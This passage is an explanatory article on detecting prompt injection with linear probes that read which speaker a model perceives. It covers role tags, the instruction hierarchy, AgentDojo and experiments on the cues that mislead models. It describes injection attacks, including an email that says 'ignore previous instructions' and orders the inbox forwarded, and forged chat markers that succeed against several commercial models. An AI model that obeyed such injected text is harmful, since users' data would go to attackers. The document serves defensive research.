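# Detecting Prompt Injection Before Generation with Linear Probes of the Perceived Speaker

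## What are roles, prompt injection and linear probes?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). An attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. One way to catch these attacks is to examine the model's internal estimate of who wrote each part of its input. A linear probe, which is a very small classifier, can read this estimate before the model produces any output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built such probes and traced prompt injection to errors in the estimate, where the model gives a stranger's text the user's authority because the text sounds like the user's.

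### Roles

A chatbot's interface shows separate turns, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some text. A formatting script called a chat template joins the messages and inserts role tags, special tokens that mark where each message begins and whose it is. Formats can differ even between models that share the same base model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, compares two such models. One wraps each user message in a pair of instruction markers, and the other puts a marker with the speaker's role before every message. Either model would perform much worse with the wrong markers.

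OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025) documents the template for the company's gpt-oss models and includes an example with a tool, which is a program that the model can call. The user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model notes in its private reasoning that it needs a weather function, then writes the call. The application runs the function, appends the result as a new message under the function's name, adds the tokens that open an assistant message, and sends the whole string back to the model. That string contains the question, the private reasoning, the call and the outside data, separated only by tags.

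Ye and colleagues work with five roles: system (the operator's standing instructions), user, assistant (the model's replies), reasoning (the model's working notes, or chain of thought, CoT) and tool. Templates divide these roles differently. Harmony, for example, adds a developer role beneath system and puts reasoning under assistant. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, a companion essay by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), traces the tags that mark these roles to a formatting trick. Around 2020, people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts so that a model would answer a question instead of continuing it with another question. ChatGPT turned these labels into tags that only software can insert. If someone types out a tag, the provider's software can break it into ordinary characters, so an attacker controls the words of a message but not its tag.

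Roles also carry authority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, gives system messages the highest privilege, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives tool messages and quoted text "No Authority". A model may use them as information but should ignore any instructions in them unless someone with authority has delegated authority to them, as a user does by writing "follow the steps in this file". OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

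A standard model's architecture does not enforce this ranking. Wallace and colleagues likened the situation to an operating system in which every instruction runs with full privileges. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore lower-ranked instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones, as if it had never seen them. Two years later, OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reported that further training raised GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between developer and user from 0.83 to 0.95. Models thus learn to respect roles through training, and they can fail to do so. The ranking is also coarse, because every instruction inside one type of message gets the same privilege (*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, 2026). An email from a colleague and an email from a fraudster both arrive as tool output, so they rank the same.

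### Prompt injection

Wallace and colleagues illustrate the attack with an email assistant that can read, send and forward messages. A user asks it to read the latest email. The assistant calls its reading function, which returns the email's text as tool output. The email is from Bob, who proposes a meeting at ten and then adds an order to ignore previous instructions and forward every email in the inbox to his address. A model that respects the hierarchy tells the user about the meeting, while a hijacked model starts forwarding the emails.

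This is an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in third-party content that the agent reads. An agent is an LLM that uses tools to carry out tasks. In a direct prompt injection, the end user types the instruction, for example to make a translation service do something other than translate. Indirect injection is the main concern for agents because the victim is a user who did nothing wrong and may never see the injected text.

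Bob's order would be legitimate if the user had typed it, since people do forward their mail. It is an attack because of where it came from, so a filter that looks only at the wording of a request misses the most important fact. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist. It might recognise that the order is in tool output, which has no authority to give commands; they call this role perception. Or it might recognise a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" from attacks in its training data, which they call attack memorization. The model doesn't follow Bob's order in either case, so an observer can't tell them apart from its reply alone. But memorization easily fails when an attacker finds new wording, while role perception should work whatever the phrasing. Determining which one the model relies on requires examining its internal states.

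### Hidden states and prefill

A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, usually written **h**, and in current models it has thousands of entries. By the middle of the stack, the hidden state at the word "forward" in Bob's email can hold the word's meaning and much about its context, such as that the sentence is a command and that a tool tag opened the message.

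During prefill, the model processes the whole input and computes hidden states for all of it. It then generates output one token at a time. Tool calls are part of this output. Under Harmony, the model writes the call as text and ends it with a special token, and the application then runs the function. A probe reading taken at prefill therefore comes before the model has responded to the input or acted on it.

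This sequence repeats for an agent. The application adds each tool result to the stream and invokes the model again, so a monitor can take a new reading each time. In the email example, the useful time to take one is after the assistant has fetched Bob's message and before it has forwarded anything. That reading cannot undo earlier tool calls, and it does not cover content the agent has not yet fetched.

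Researchers also have to choose which tokens to read. Ye and colleagues average the hidden states over the tokens of the injected command. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) instead describes a single reading at the end of the input, where the template opens the assistant's reply. The model has processed all the input by that position, so one vector can summarise the whole context. Averaging gives more information about a particular passage, but it requires knowing which passage to examine.

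### Linear probes

A linear probe turns a hidden state into a probability:

p = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector **w** holds one weight for each entry of **h**, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, sums the results and adds b. The sigmoid function σ then maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if a toy hidden state has two entries, **h** = (2, −1), and the probe has weights **w** = (0.9, 0.3) and b = −0.5, the total is 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. A probe that recognises user text would therefore give this token about a 73% probability of belonging to the user.

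Researchers find **w** and b by collecting hidden states with known labels y (1 if the property holds, 0 if not) and minimising the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. This cross-entropy grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong. The language model stays fixed during training. In the exposure study, the researchers first rescaled each entry of the hidden state to a common range, then trained a separate probe for every layer, with five passes through the data. When there are more than two answers, as with the five roles, the probe has a set of weights for each and returns probabilities that add up to one. Researchers train a role probe on the same text under different role tags, and it gives each token probabilities called Userness, Toolness, CoTness and so on.

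Linear probes are deliberately simple. A large classifier might work out the answer itself from other information in the hidden state, but a linear probe can only add up weighted entries. If it succeeds on new examples, the model has already put the information into an easily readable form. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe will also learn anything that happens to separate its training labels. If every injected email in the training set is written in capital letters, the probe may learn to detect capital letters.

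Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a way to study what the layers of a neural network contribute. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* the research behind probes that Google has deployed in its Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes add little computation because they use hidden states that the model computes anyway.

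### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. ASR measures the model's behavior, so evaluating a detector requires other measures, which can be defined with a small invented example.

Suppose a probe scores nine emails. Four contain an injection and score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Five are harmless and score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. If the probe raises an alarm for every email that scores above a threshold of 0.5, it catches three of the four injections, a recall of 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless emails, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but lowers recall to 50%. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted combination of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms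 over ordinary traffic.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank the emails, regardless of the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless email. The nine emails form twenty pairs of one attack and one harmless email, and the attack scores higher in seventeen of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable filter, because a busy system may need a tiny false-positive rate, and because an alarm is less likely to be correct when attacks are rare.

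Suppose that without the filter, the agent would obey the injections that scored 0.95 and 0.30 and ignore the other two, giving an ASR of 50%. A threshold of 0.5 stops the first but not the second, so the ASR falls only to 25%, even though the filter catches three of the four injections. Recall counts every injection equally, including those the agent would have ignored.

### AgentDojo

Much research on detecting injections uses test cases from *AgentDojo*, a simulated workplace for agents. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built it with four environments: an office suite with email, calendar and files, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a set of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of injection tasks, which are attacker goals such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment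 gave 629 security cases from 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. The benchmark can be extended, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings.

In a test run, the agent receives the user's request and chooses which tools to call. The benchmark plants the attacker's text in data the agent retrieves, such as an email body or a file. After the run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated environment to see, for example, whether money was transferred or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another LLM as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. They record separately whether the agent completed the user's task.

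The first AgentDojo results, on models from 2024, showed that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had hijacked them. Attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on both whether the model was hijacked and whether it was able to complete the task. AgentDojo partly checks for this by also giving the agent the injection tasks as ordinary user requests, to see whether it can do them.

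### What a monitor might detect

"Detecting prompt injection" can mean answering any of four questions:

1. Is an injection present in the input?
2. Does the model register it?
3. Whom does the model take to be speaking?
4. Will the model obey?

Presence is a property of the text, so a scanner can look for an injection without using the model. Registration means that the model's hidden states differ in some readable way once it has processed an injection. An exposure probe tests for this, and its label is the same whether or not the model goes on to obey. A role probe measures the perceived speaker, which is whether the hidden states at Bob's order resemble those of user text or of tool output. Obedience is a behaviour, so a monitor can only predict it before generation.

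The answers often differ for the same email. The assistant may register Bob's order, represent it correctly as tool output, and still report the meeting. An alarm based on exposure would be accurate, but stopping the run would deny the user a correct answer. Or the assistant may mistake the order for the user's and still refuse, because sending out an entire inbox looks dangerous.

The assistant can also obey an instruction in tool output without mistaking who wrote it. If the user has asked it to handle whatever Bob needs, the assistant may correctly identify whose words it is reading and still forward the mail. Userness would then stay low, and a role probe that checks tool output for high Userness would not raise an alarm.

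## How is a probe trained to read who the model thinks is speaking?

To train a role probe, researchers need hidden states labeled by role. The chat template already marks the role of every message in saved chats, but in ordinary chats the writing style varies with the tags. Text in user tags tends to be questions and requests, text in reasoning tags sounds like someone working through a problem, and tool output is often raw data. A probe trained on such chats could therefore reach near-perfect accuracy just by detecting question-like text, and its accuracy would not reveal this. It would then fail on injections, the case that matters most. An injection is a request inside tool tags, so its style suggests a user while its tag marks a tool, and a researcher could not tell whether a high Userness reflected the style or the tag.

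### The same text in five tags

Ye and colleagues wrapped identical text in every role tag to separate the effect of the tags from that of writing style. In an example from their companion essay, the model receives the snippet "Beginners BBQ Class!" five times, as a system message, a user message, reasoning, an assistant reply and tool output. Because the words are the same, any difference between the hidden states at "BBQ" must come from the tag. Attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, passes information about the opening tag to the words that follow it.

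The training data for each language model comes from 250 passages of 1,024 tokens, sampled from C4 and Dolma3, two large collections of pretraining text. Five copies of each passage make 1,250 sequences, or 1.28 million tokens. Training uses only the passage tokens and excludes the tag tokens, because a probe could otherwise identify a user tag from the tag itself without learning anything about its effect on the text inside.

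If the tags had no effect, the hidden states would be identical in all five copies, and the probe would have to make the same prediction for all five. The best it could do would be to assign each role a probability of 20%, which gives a cross-entropy of ln 5, or about 1.61. If the probe does better than that on new passages, the tags must have changed the hidden states. Topic, vocabulary and grammar can't help, because they occur equally often under every label.

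Copying would balance the labels even if the passages came from chats, but neutral web text has the further advantage of leaving the tag as the main clue to the role. If a passage that sounds like a user were tagged as tool output, its style and its tag would shift the hidden state in different directions.

### Nested tags and position

Some templates do not give every role its own tag. In Harmony, reasoning and replies share the assistant tag and differ only in the channel label that follows it. Other templates mark off the reasoning inside the assistant's message and put the reply after it. To place a passage in the assistant role, researchers therefore need to put some reasoning before it, so that the string resembles those the model processes in normal use.

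Ye and colleagues used random filler for this. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, reproduced the method for two other models and described one way to add the filler. They put a reasoning block of unrelated text before each assistant passage. The block's length varied randomly up to 512 tokens and averaged about 57. They also dropped the first 32 tokens of every passage from training, probably because the words right after a tag can carry traces of it that soon fade.

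Filler pushes the passage further along the sequence, and hidden states carry information about position as well as meaning. If assistant passages always began later than user passages, a probe could separate the two by position alone. The risk is greatest for the system role, since a system message normally opens the conversation. Ye and colleagues therefore kept token positions identical across the five variants, so position was unrelated to the label in their training data.

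### From a hidden state to Userness

With five possible answers, the probe is a multinomial logistic regression. It first computes a score for each role k, using that role's own weights and constant:

z_k = **w**_k · **h** + b_k

The softmax function then turns the five scores into probabilities:

P(role k | **h**) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum in the denominator runs over all five roles. Here is an example with invented scores for one token:

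| Role | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.095 |
| User | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.632 |
| Reasoning | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.031 |
| Assistant | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.052 |
| Tool | 0.8 | 2.226 | 0.190 |

The exponentials add up to about 11.69, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The token's Userness is the probability for the user role, about 0.63, and its Toolness is about 0.19. Systemness, CoTness and Assistantness are the probabilities for the other three roles.

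Suppose this token comes from a web page that the agent has fetched, so the application can identify its true role as tool. A Userness of 0.63 means that the token's hidden state looks more like those of tokens in user tags than like those of tokens in any other tag. The score describes the model's internal representation, as measured by this probe at this layer, rather than the probability that the user wrote the token.

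The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to all five scores would change nothing. The user score is 1.2 above the tool score, which makes user e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable as tool. The probe has no "none of these" option, so even text that resembles no role receives probabilities that add up to one. The probabilities also depend on which roles are included. With only user and tool, the same two scores would give a Userness of 0.77. Edelman and colleagues tried many combinations of roles. Their best probe for one model used all the roles, while the best for the other used only user, assistant and tool.

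With five roles, the cross-entropy for a token is −log of the probability the probe gives the correct tag. The loss is 0.46 if the token in the table is in user tags and 1.66 if it is in tool tags. In the second case, training will lower the user score and raise the tool score for hidden states like this one.

### Choosing the penalty

A hidden state with 3,000 entries gives a five-role probe 15,000 weights. A training set of 1.28 million tokens sounds ample for that, but the tokens come from only 250 passages, and tokens in the same passage have much in common. The probe can therefore fit accidents of those passages. Regularisation limits this by adding a penalty for large weights. Edelman and colleagues minimised

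½‖**W**‖² + C Σ_i CE_i

where **W** holds all the weights, CE_i is the cross-entropy on token i, and C sets how much accuracy counts against the penalty. A small C keeps the weights small. A large C lets the probe follow its training data closely.

Ye and colleagues tried a range of penalties. Edelman and colleagues searched from C = 0.0001 to C = 1,000 and found that the best setting was 0.01 for one model and 1,000 for the other, though the two probes also differed in layer and list of roles.

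The penalty affects the probe's probabilities as well as its accuracy. Small weights produce scores that are close together, which in turn produce probabilities near 20%. Two probes can rank the same tokens in the same order while one gives a Userness of 0.4 and the other 0.9. A threshold chosen for one probe therefore does not carry over to another, and it is safest to compare Userness only between texts scored by the same probe.

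### Choosing the layer

Ye and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and by default reported results from the middle of the model, where earlier research had found that hidden states carry the most meaning. In the first layers, attention has had little chance to combine the tag with the text. In the last layers, the choice of the next token dominates the hidden states of text the model writes.

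Researchers must also decide where within a layer to read. Each layer has an attention stage followed by a small neural network, the MLP, which processes each token separately. The original probes read the vector between the two stages. Edelman and colleagues tested that vector, the vector after the whole layer, and one long vector that joined the vectors from all the layers.

The search found no layer that suited both models. The best probe for Qwen3.5-27B read layer 60, close to the output, while the best for Gemma 4 31B used all the layers at once. Each was the best at detecting attacks among more than a hundred candidates for its model. The best layer for detecting attacks may not be the one that most faithfully reflects the perceived speaker, so this search does not show that the middle layer was a bad choice for measurement.

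The choice of layer can change the numbers considerably, even within one model. When Mogford, a security tester, repeated the work on gpt-oss-20b, one measure of the effect of style was about 87% at layer 8 and about 67% at layer 12, the layer used in the original study. The direction of the result was the same at both layers. Any reported level of Userness or CoTness should therefore include the layer at which it was measured.

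### From tokens to a passage

The probe gives a separate reading for each token, but an injection spans many tokens, and their readings vary. When Ye and colleagues studied commands hidden in web pages, they averaged the Userness of the tokens in each command, leaving out the rest of the page and any words the attacker had placed around the command. This let them compare the same command in different surroundings without including the surrounding words' readings in the score.

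Applying the probe to each token and then averaging the Userness readings gives a different result from averaging the hidden states first. Take a simplified probe with only two roles, user and tool, and a two-token command. The user score is 4 above the tool score at the first token and 1 below it at the second. The Userness readings are 0.98 and 0.27, which average about 0.63. If a researcher averaged the hidden states first and then applied the probe, the score difference would be 1.5 and the Userness 0.82. Averaging the states gives extreme tokens more influence because the sigmoid no longer limits each token's contribution to a number between 0 and 1.

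Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, also averaged activations when they trained role probes for two newer models. They averaged over at most 16 positions in the passage, using layer 20 of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and layer 16 of Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it.

Averaging Userness over a command's tokens works well when the researcher planted the command and knows where it begins and ends. Averaging over a whole page can hide the command. For example, if a 40-token command averages 0.8 and the rest of a 2,000-token page averages 0.05, the whole page averages only 0.065. When Edelman and colleagues used probes as detectors, they took the highest score of any token so that an attacker could not lower the result by adding harmless text.

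### Testing the probe

A role probe has to pass two tests before researchers can rely on its readings. In the first, it must identify the tag around neutral passages that were not in its training data. With five equally common roles, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Researchers have to split the data by passage. Otherwise, the user copy of a passage could be in the training set and the tool copy in the test set, and the probe would be tested on words it was trained on. Gupta and Tembey fitted their probes on 630 documents and tested them on 70 others.

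Success on this test shows that tags affect the hidden states in a way that a linear probe can detect in new text. The effect may differ in a conversation, where messages are shorter, several roles appear in turn, and the text is not neutral.

The second test therefore uses real conversations with their correct tags. The probe was trained on web text and never on dialogue, so it must generalize to a different kind of input. In a chat about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, the reasoning tokens had an average CoTness of 85%, against 3% for user tokens and 5% for assistant tokens. Ye and colleagues also ran a broader check on four models, using 200 conversations from two public collections, OpenAssistant and ToxicChat. They kept the human messages and had each model write new replies in its own style.

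In the second test, high CoTness on real reasoning shows that the probe still works on dialogue, but not whether it is responding to the reasoning tag or to the style of the reasoning. Tags and style agree in a correctly tagged conversation, just as they do in the chats that the researchers chose not to train on. To find out which one the probe is responding to, researchers have to remove the tags or make them conflict with the style.

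In their essay, Ye and colleagues report strong linear separation between user and assistant text in every model they tested, but in fewer models for reasoning text. They found that gpt-oss-20b separated all the roles especially well, and they used it for their detailed studies of CoTness. When a probe fails for some role, the model may not distinguish that role from the others, or it may represent the distinction in a form that a linear probe can't read.

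### What the design leaves open

The matched copies keep the probe from learning the most obvious shortcuts, such as that users write about certain topics, that tool output contains more numbers, or that system messages come first, because none of these patterns exist in its training data. The training labels are tags, though, while the probe is supposed to measure the speaker that the model perceives. The method therefore assumes that the model perceives the tagged speaker when nothing in the text contradicts the tag, which is plausible for neutral web text.

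A linear probe measures how far a hidden state extends in certain directions, so anything else the model encodes along those directions also changes the score. For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries, and the user score minus the tool score equals the first entry. Real user tags increase the first entry. Suppose the model also records whether text sounds like a request by moving the hidden state along (0.6, 0.8). Moving two units in that direction adds 1.2 to the first entry, which makes user 3.3 times as probable relative to tool as before, even though the tag has not changed. The same movement adds 1.6 to the second entry, which doesn't affect this comparison.

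Training on neutral text does little to prevent the probe from responding to writing style. The probe learns to ignore features that vary within its training passages, such as topic, because relying on them would cause errors. But web pages seldom contain the clipped notes of a reasoning model or a user's requests to an assistant, so the probe is penalized little for being sensitive to those styles. Training alone can't guarantee that it will ignore them.

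This leaves two explanations if a probe responds to style. The model may have a single internal feature for "this is the user speaking", which both tags and style activate. Or it may have separate features for the tag and the style, which happen to overlap in the directions the probe reads. Ye and colleagues favour the first, but they qualify it in a footnote as sameness "up to overlapping linear projections", which allows for the second.

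Two random directions in a 3,000-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, so a text style is unlikely to align with a role's probe direction by chance. If user-style text reliably raises Userness and reasoning-style text reliably raises CoTness, the model has probably learned to associate each style with its role. That association is enough to make the probe useful for measurement, but it does not establish that the model uses one feature for both style and role.

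In his replication, Mogford compared fake reasoning written in the model's own style with versions that made the same argument in plainer language. In the one model he tested, about 95% of the difference between their hidden states lay outside the directions that the role probe measures. A large remainder is to be expected, since rewording a passage changes its vocabulary and grammar as well as its apparent speaker. But any of that remainder could also affect what the model does. In a comment on Mogford's post, a researcher who co-wrote the original paper agreed that the probe's directions are "downstream measurements of the internal role feature", not the vector that causes the model's behaviour.

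The training data also consists of single messages, whereas an agent reads a long exchange in which the role changes many times. The probe learns how one tag affects one passage, but it isn't trained on text that follows several other speakers. Edelman and colleagues later trained their own detectors on whole conversations made of random tokens instead.

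## Which cues tell a model who is speaking?

To find out whether role probes respond to tags or to writing style, Ye and colleagues changed the tags of a conversation and left the words alone. They used the gardening chat with gpt-oss-20b, in which a user asks how to grow tomatoes and then where to plant them in Austin, Texas, and the model writes private notes before each answer. They ran three versions through the model: one with the correct tags, one with no tags, and one with the whole chat inside a single user message. The average readings hardly changed:

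| Text | Reading | Correct tags | No tags | One user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's notes | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's questions | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's answers | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Inside the user message, the notes had a Userness of 2% and the answers 1%, although both now had the user's tag. Ye and colleagues concluded that the model recognises its own reasoning by style, and that style outweighs the tag when the two conflict.

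However, all three versions keep the messages in their original order, so position remained a clue alongside style after the tags were removed. Notes that come between a question and an answer are probably reasoning, whatever their wording. The experiment shows that this model didn't need the tags, but it doesn't separate the effect of a passage's style from the effect of its place in the exchange.

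### Four models

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison on 200 conversations with four models, but wrapped each conversation in tool tags, as in an injection. If the models identified the speaker by the tag, the Userness of the user's messages would fall to about zero.

| Model | Userness of user text in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
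| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Tool tags had even less effect on the models' own replies, which had an Assistantness between 85% and 98%. This pattern appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones.

The tags still had some effect. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Toolness of user text rose from 4.1% in user tags to 19.5% in tool tags. Converting the average probabilities back into probe scores shows roughly how much each cue counts. The user score exceeds the tool score by ln(83.6/4.1) ≈ 3.0 in user tags and by ln(75.7/19.5) ≈ 1.4 in tool tags. If the two tags shift this gap by equal amounts in opposite directions, the text contributes about 2.2 and the tag adds or subtracts about 0.8. Averages of probabilities don't convert exactly into averages of scores, but the calculation suggests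 that the tag counts, though less than the text, and that Ye and colleagues' description of the gardening chat, "the tag is ignored", is too strong.

A real injection is also a milder case than a whole conversation in tool tags, because the text around the injection sounds like tool output. When Ye and colleagues planted commands in 100 web pages, the commands averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness.

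### Words, syntax and labels

Ye and colleagues removed some features of style one at a time. The fake reasoning they had placed in user messages to gpt-oss-20b had an average CoTness of 79%. Another model rewrote each passage to change a single feature while keeping the argument. Replacing "we" and "us" with third-person wording lowered CoTness only to 75%. Replacing "The user", a phrase typical of the model's notes, lowered it to 65%. Turning the clipped fragments into normal sentences had the largest effect of any single change, lowering it to 42%. Making all the changes together lowered it to 20%.

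One cue was a missing space. In this model's template, reasoning begins immediately after a tag, so its first word has no leading space. The tokenizer represents "The" with one token when it has no leading space and another when it does. Of the two, only the token without the space strongly raised CoTness by itself. The missing space predicts the role in the text the model has processed, although no human reader would call it a matter of style.

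Plain-text labels can also raise Userness. Ye and colleagues put the same command inside 212 different wrappers and measured the Userness of the command alone, so any difference came from the text around it. Some wrappers stated who was speaking, some copied the message markers of other models' chat templates, and some contained only irrelevant text. Wrappers that attributed the command to a user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

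### Position

Position was the strongest cue Ye and colleagues found for the system role. They took 200 conversations, removed the tags, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt at token 100 with its correct tags. The untagged text at the very start had a Systemness of nearly 100%, although it was a random piece of chat, and Systemness fell almost continuously from there. The real system prompt had a Systemness of about 5%, similar to the untagged text just before it. Even when the system prompt came first, its Systemness dropped quickly as it went on.

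gpt-oss-20b normally receives its system prompt at the start, so position and tag agree in almost everything it processes. A system prompt that follows a hundred tokens of shuffled chat is far from that, and Ye and colleagues ran this test on one model only. But earlier work on other models had pointed to the same cue. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, studied what models learn when researchers train them to tell system messages from user messages.

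The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples in which the user message could be read as either data or an instruction. In one example, the system message asks the model to classify questions as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user message asks what would happen if humans could live forever. The right response is "Hypothetical". The training data contained no attacks, so the model could not learn to resist them by memorizing their wording. The researchers then attacked the model while it guarded a password.

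The model did well against some attacks, but it tended to follow user messages that contained the kinds of task it was trained on, such as checking grammar. Wang and colleagues therefore swapped the contents of the system and user messages. The outputs stayed largely the same, which suggests that the model identified the system message by its type of task. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the model's success rate against one set of attacks from 33% to 96%.

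The retrained model had a different weakness. It followed the password instruction reliably only when that instruction opened the system prompt. When a few harmless general sentences came first, its accuracy on one attack fell from 100% to below 50%. To rule out an effect of the sentences' meaning, the researchers replaced them with blank filler in one test and changed only the position numbers that the model receives with the tokens in another. In both tests, the farther the password instruction was from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction.

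Wang and colleagues suspected that pretraining makes models very good at marking the first few tokens of an input but gives them little practice with the delimiters between roles. They therefore left a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages. For example, if the system message ends at position 8, a gap of 512 moves the first user token from position 9 to 521. Fine-tuning with such a gap raised success on one attack set from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma-2-9b-it. On another set, Llama improved only from 33% to 37%. Training the delimiter tokens themselves had almost no effect.

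Those experiments measure behaviour, so they don't show why a model ignores a swap between system and user. It might not register the change, or it might register it and disregard the hierarchy. Ye and colleagues' readings favour the first explanation, at least in gpt-oss-20b.

The first instruction does not always take priority, though. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, point out that sources usually differ in three ways at once: where their text appears, which chat role carries it, and what label names it. Their benchmark has 1,080 scenarios with conflicting instructions, such as five ways of capitalising the same field names. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the scenarios from a guide, and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers varied position, role and label while keeping the text fixed, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 models with downloadable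 weights.

When two conflicting lines shared a message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before replying. When the lines were in separate messages, models followed the first in 23% to 63% of such replies. The Qwen 3 models followed an operator's instruction at the start of the system message in 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later lines, and the Qwen 3.5 models did so in 12% to 42%. The figure was 63% for gpt-oss-20b and 76% for gpt-oss-120b, both of which OpenAI trained to rank system and developer messages above user messages.

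Placing an instruction in its real role sometimes made models less likely to follow it. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model followed an operator's line at the start over a competing instruction less often when the line was in the system message than when it was labelled text in a user message. This drop did not appear in formatting tasks. The comparison also changes the line's position relative to the tool definitions, which chat templates put in the system or developer turn.

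Low Systemness does not show that a tag has stopped affecting behaviour. When Laddha and colleagues put the operator's line last, gpt-oss followed it in about 88% of conflicts when it was a real developer message, but in only 54% to 63% when it was labelled user text. The true role therefore had a large effect late in the input, where Ye and colleagues' probe had found almost no Systemness. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Harmony treats system and developer as separate roles and the tests differ in other ways.

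### Content and structure

Edelman and colleagues group the possible cues into content and structure. Content cues are the style and meaning of a message, including how it fits the conversation. Structure cues are the tokens around it that mark its boundaries and name its role. The secure method is to find the most recent special token, a structure cue that outside text cannot contain, and read the role that follows it. But a model could also rely on content, or treat anything that looks like a message header as a real one. All of these methods give the right answer on ordinary conversations, so ordinary training does little to favor the secure one.

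Edelman and colleagues' "Who Said What" test measures which cues mislead a model. They put a conversation in the model's context, choose a snippet that occurs only once, and ask the model whether the message containing it was a tool result. They compare the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". A model's answer about authorship is not the same as its internal estimate, but in separate tests, models misattributed part of a tool message exactly when it came from an injection that had fooled them.

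The test has two versions. To test misleading content, the researchers merge several messages from a real agent conversation into one and ask about a part that originally had a different speaker. To test fake structure, they fill the messages with random web text, so the wording gives no clue to the speaker, and add ordinary text that imitates special tokens and role names.

The commercial models differed considerably. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake structure did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake structure. The comparison makes fake structure look slightly more effective than it is, because Edelman and colleagues used whichever imitation worked best on each model. The results also changed with the wording of the question, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the apparent trade-off between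 the two weaknesses.

Injections that combined fake structure with matching content worked on every model tested. In simple tool-use tasks, they succeeded more than 98% of the time against five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, and 72.5% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Imitation markers are probably still weaker than real ones. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) describes an experiment that keeps every character of an injection fixed and varies only whether the tokenizer turns its markers into reserved special tokens or ordinary ones. Edelman and colleagues report that the attack was less effective without the special tokens.

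Edelman and colleagues agree with Ye and colleagues that models infer the speaker from cues an attacker can forge, and that these cues often override the secure tag. But they find that style is not always the dominant cue, since Gemini 3.6 Flash largely resisted misleading content and still misjudged the speaker. They also say Ye and colleagues believe style alone decides, which is not quite fair, because the original study covered position and plain-text labels, and some of its most effective wrappers copied other models' chat markers. But its probe readings came from only four open models, and it did not compare style with fake structure. The newer tests show that the relative influence of the two varies by model.

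### How training changes the cue

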